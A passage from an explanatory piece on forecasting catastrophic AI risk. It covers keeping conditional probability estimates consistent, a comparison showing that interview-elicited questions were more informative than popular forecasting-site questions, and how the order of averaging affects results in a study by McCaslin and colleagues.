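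A lab's overall estimate can help check its other answers. Suppose a lab puts the risk at 5%, thinks there is a 20% chance of a serious containment failure by 2030, and says that such a failure would raise its estimate to 15%. To be consistent, it must lower its estimate to 2.5% if no failure occurs, because 0.2 × 15% + 0.8 × 2.5% is 5%. Many people would remember to raise their estimate after bad news but forget to lower it a little when the bad news doesn't come.

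The interviews produced better questions than forecasting websites. Nine of the 13 interview questions in the comparison scored higher than all ten popular questions from the websites. Among questions that will resolve by 2030, the interview questions were nine times as informative on average. The most informative question overall was whether AI would cause deaths on a large scale and the response would be ineffectual. The superforecasters generally valued questions about concrete harms, while the experts also valued questions about alignment. This is weak evidence about either group, because there were so few people and every expert was highly concerned about AI while every superforecaster was relatively sceptical. But it does suggest that a committee should let both worried and relaxed labs propose questions.

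The order of averaging matters here too. McCaslin and colleagues calculated the value of a question for each forecaster and then averaged the values. They note that averaging the forecasters' updates instead can give quite different results about which questions matter.

The full process took more than 20 interviews and considerable work to write the questions, so the researchers recommend shorter versions for most purposes. Rival labs could use a shorter version to agree on which tests to run before the planned step. It wouldn't produce a pooled risk estimate, because most of the events, like the cruxes in the institute's other project, aren't stages. No one knows yet whether forecasters will change their minds as much as they predicted, but the researchers hope to find out as the questions begin to resolve in 2030.
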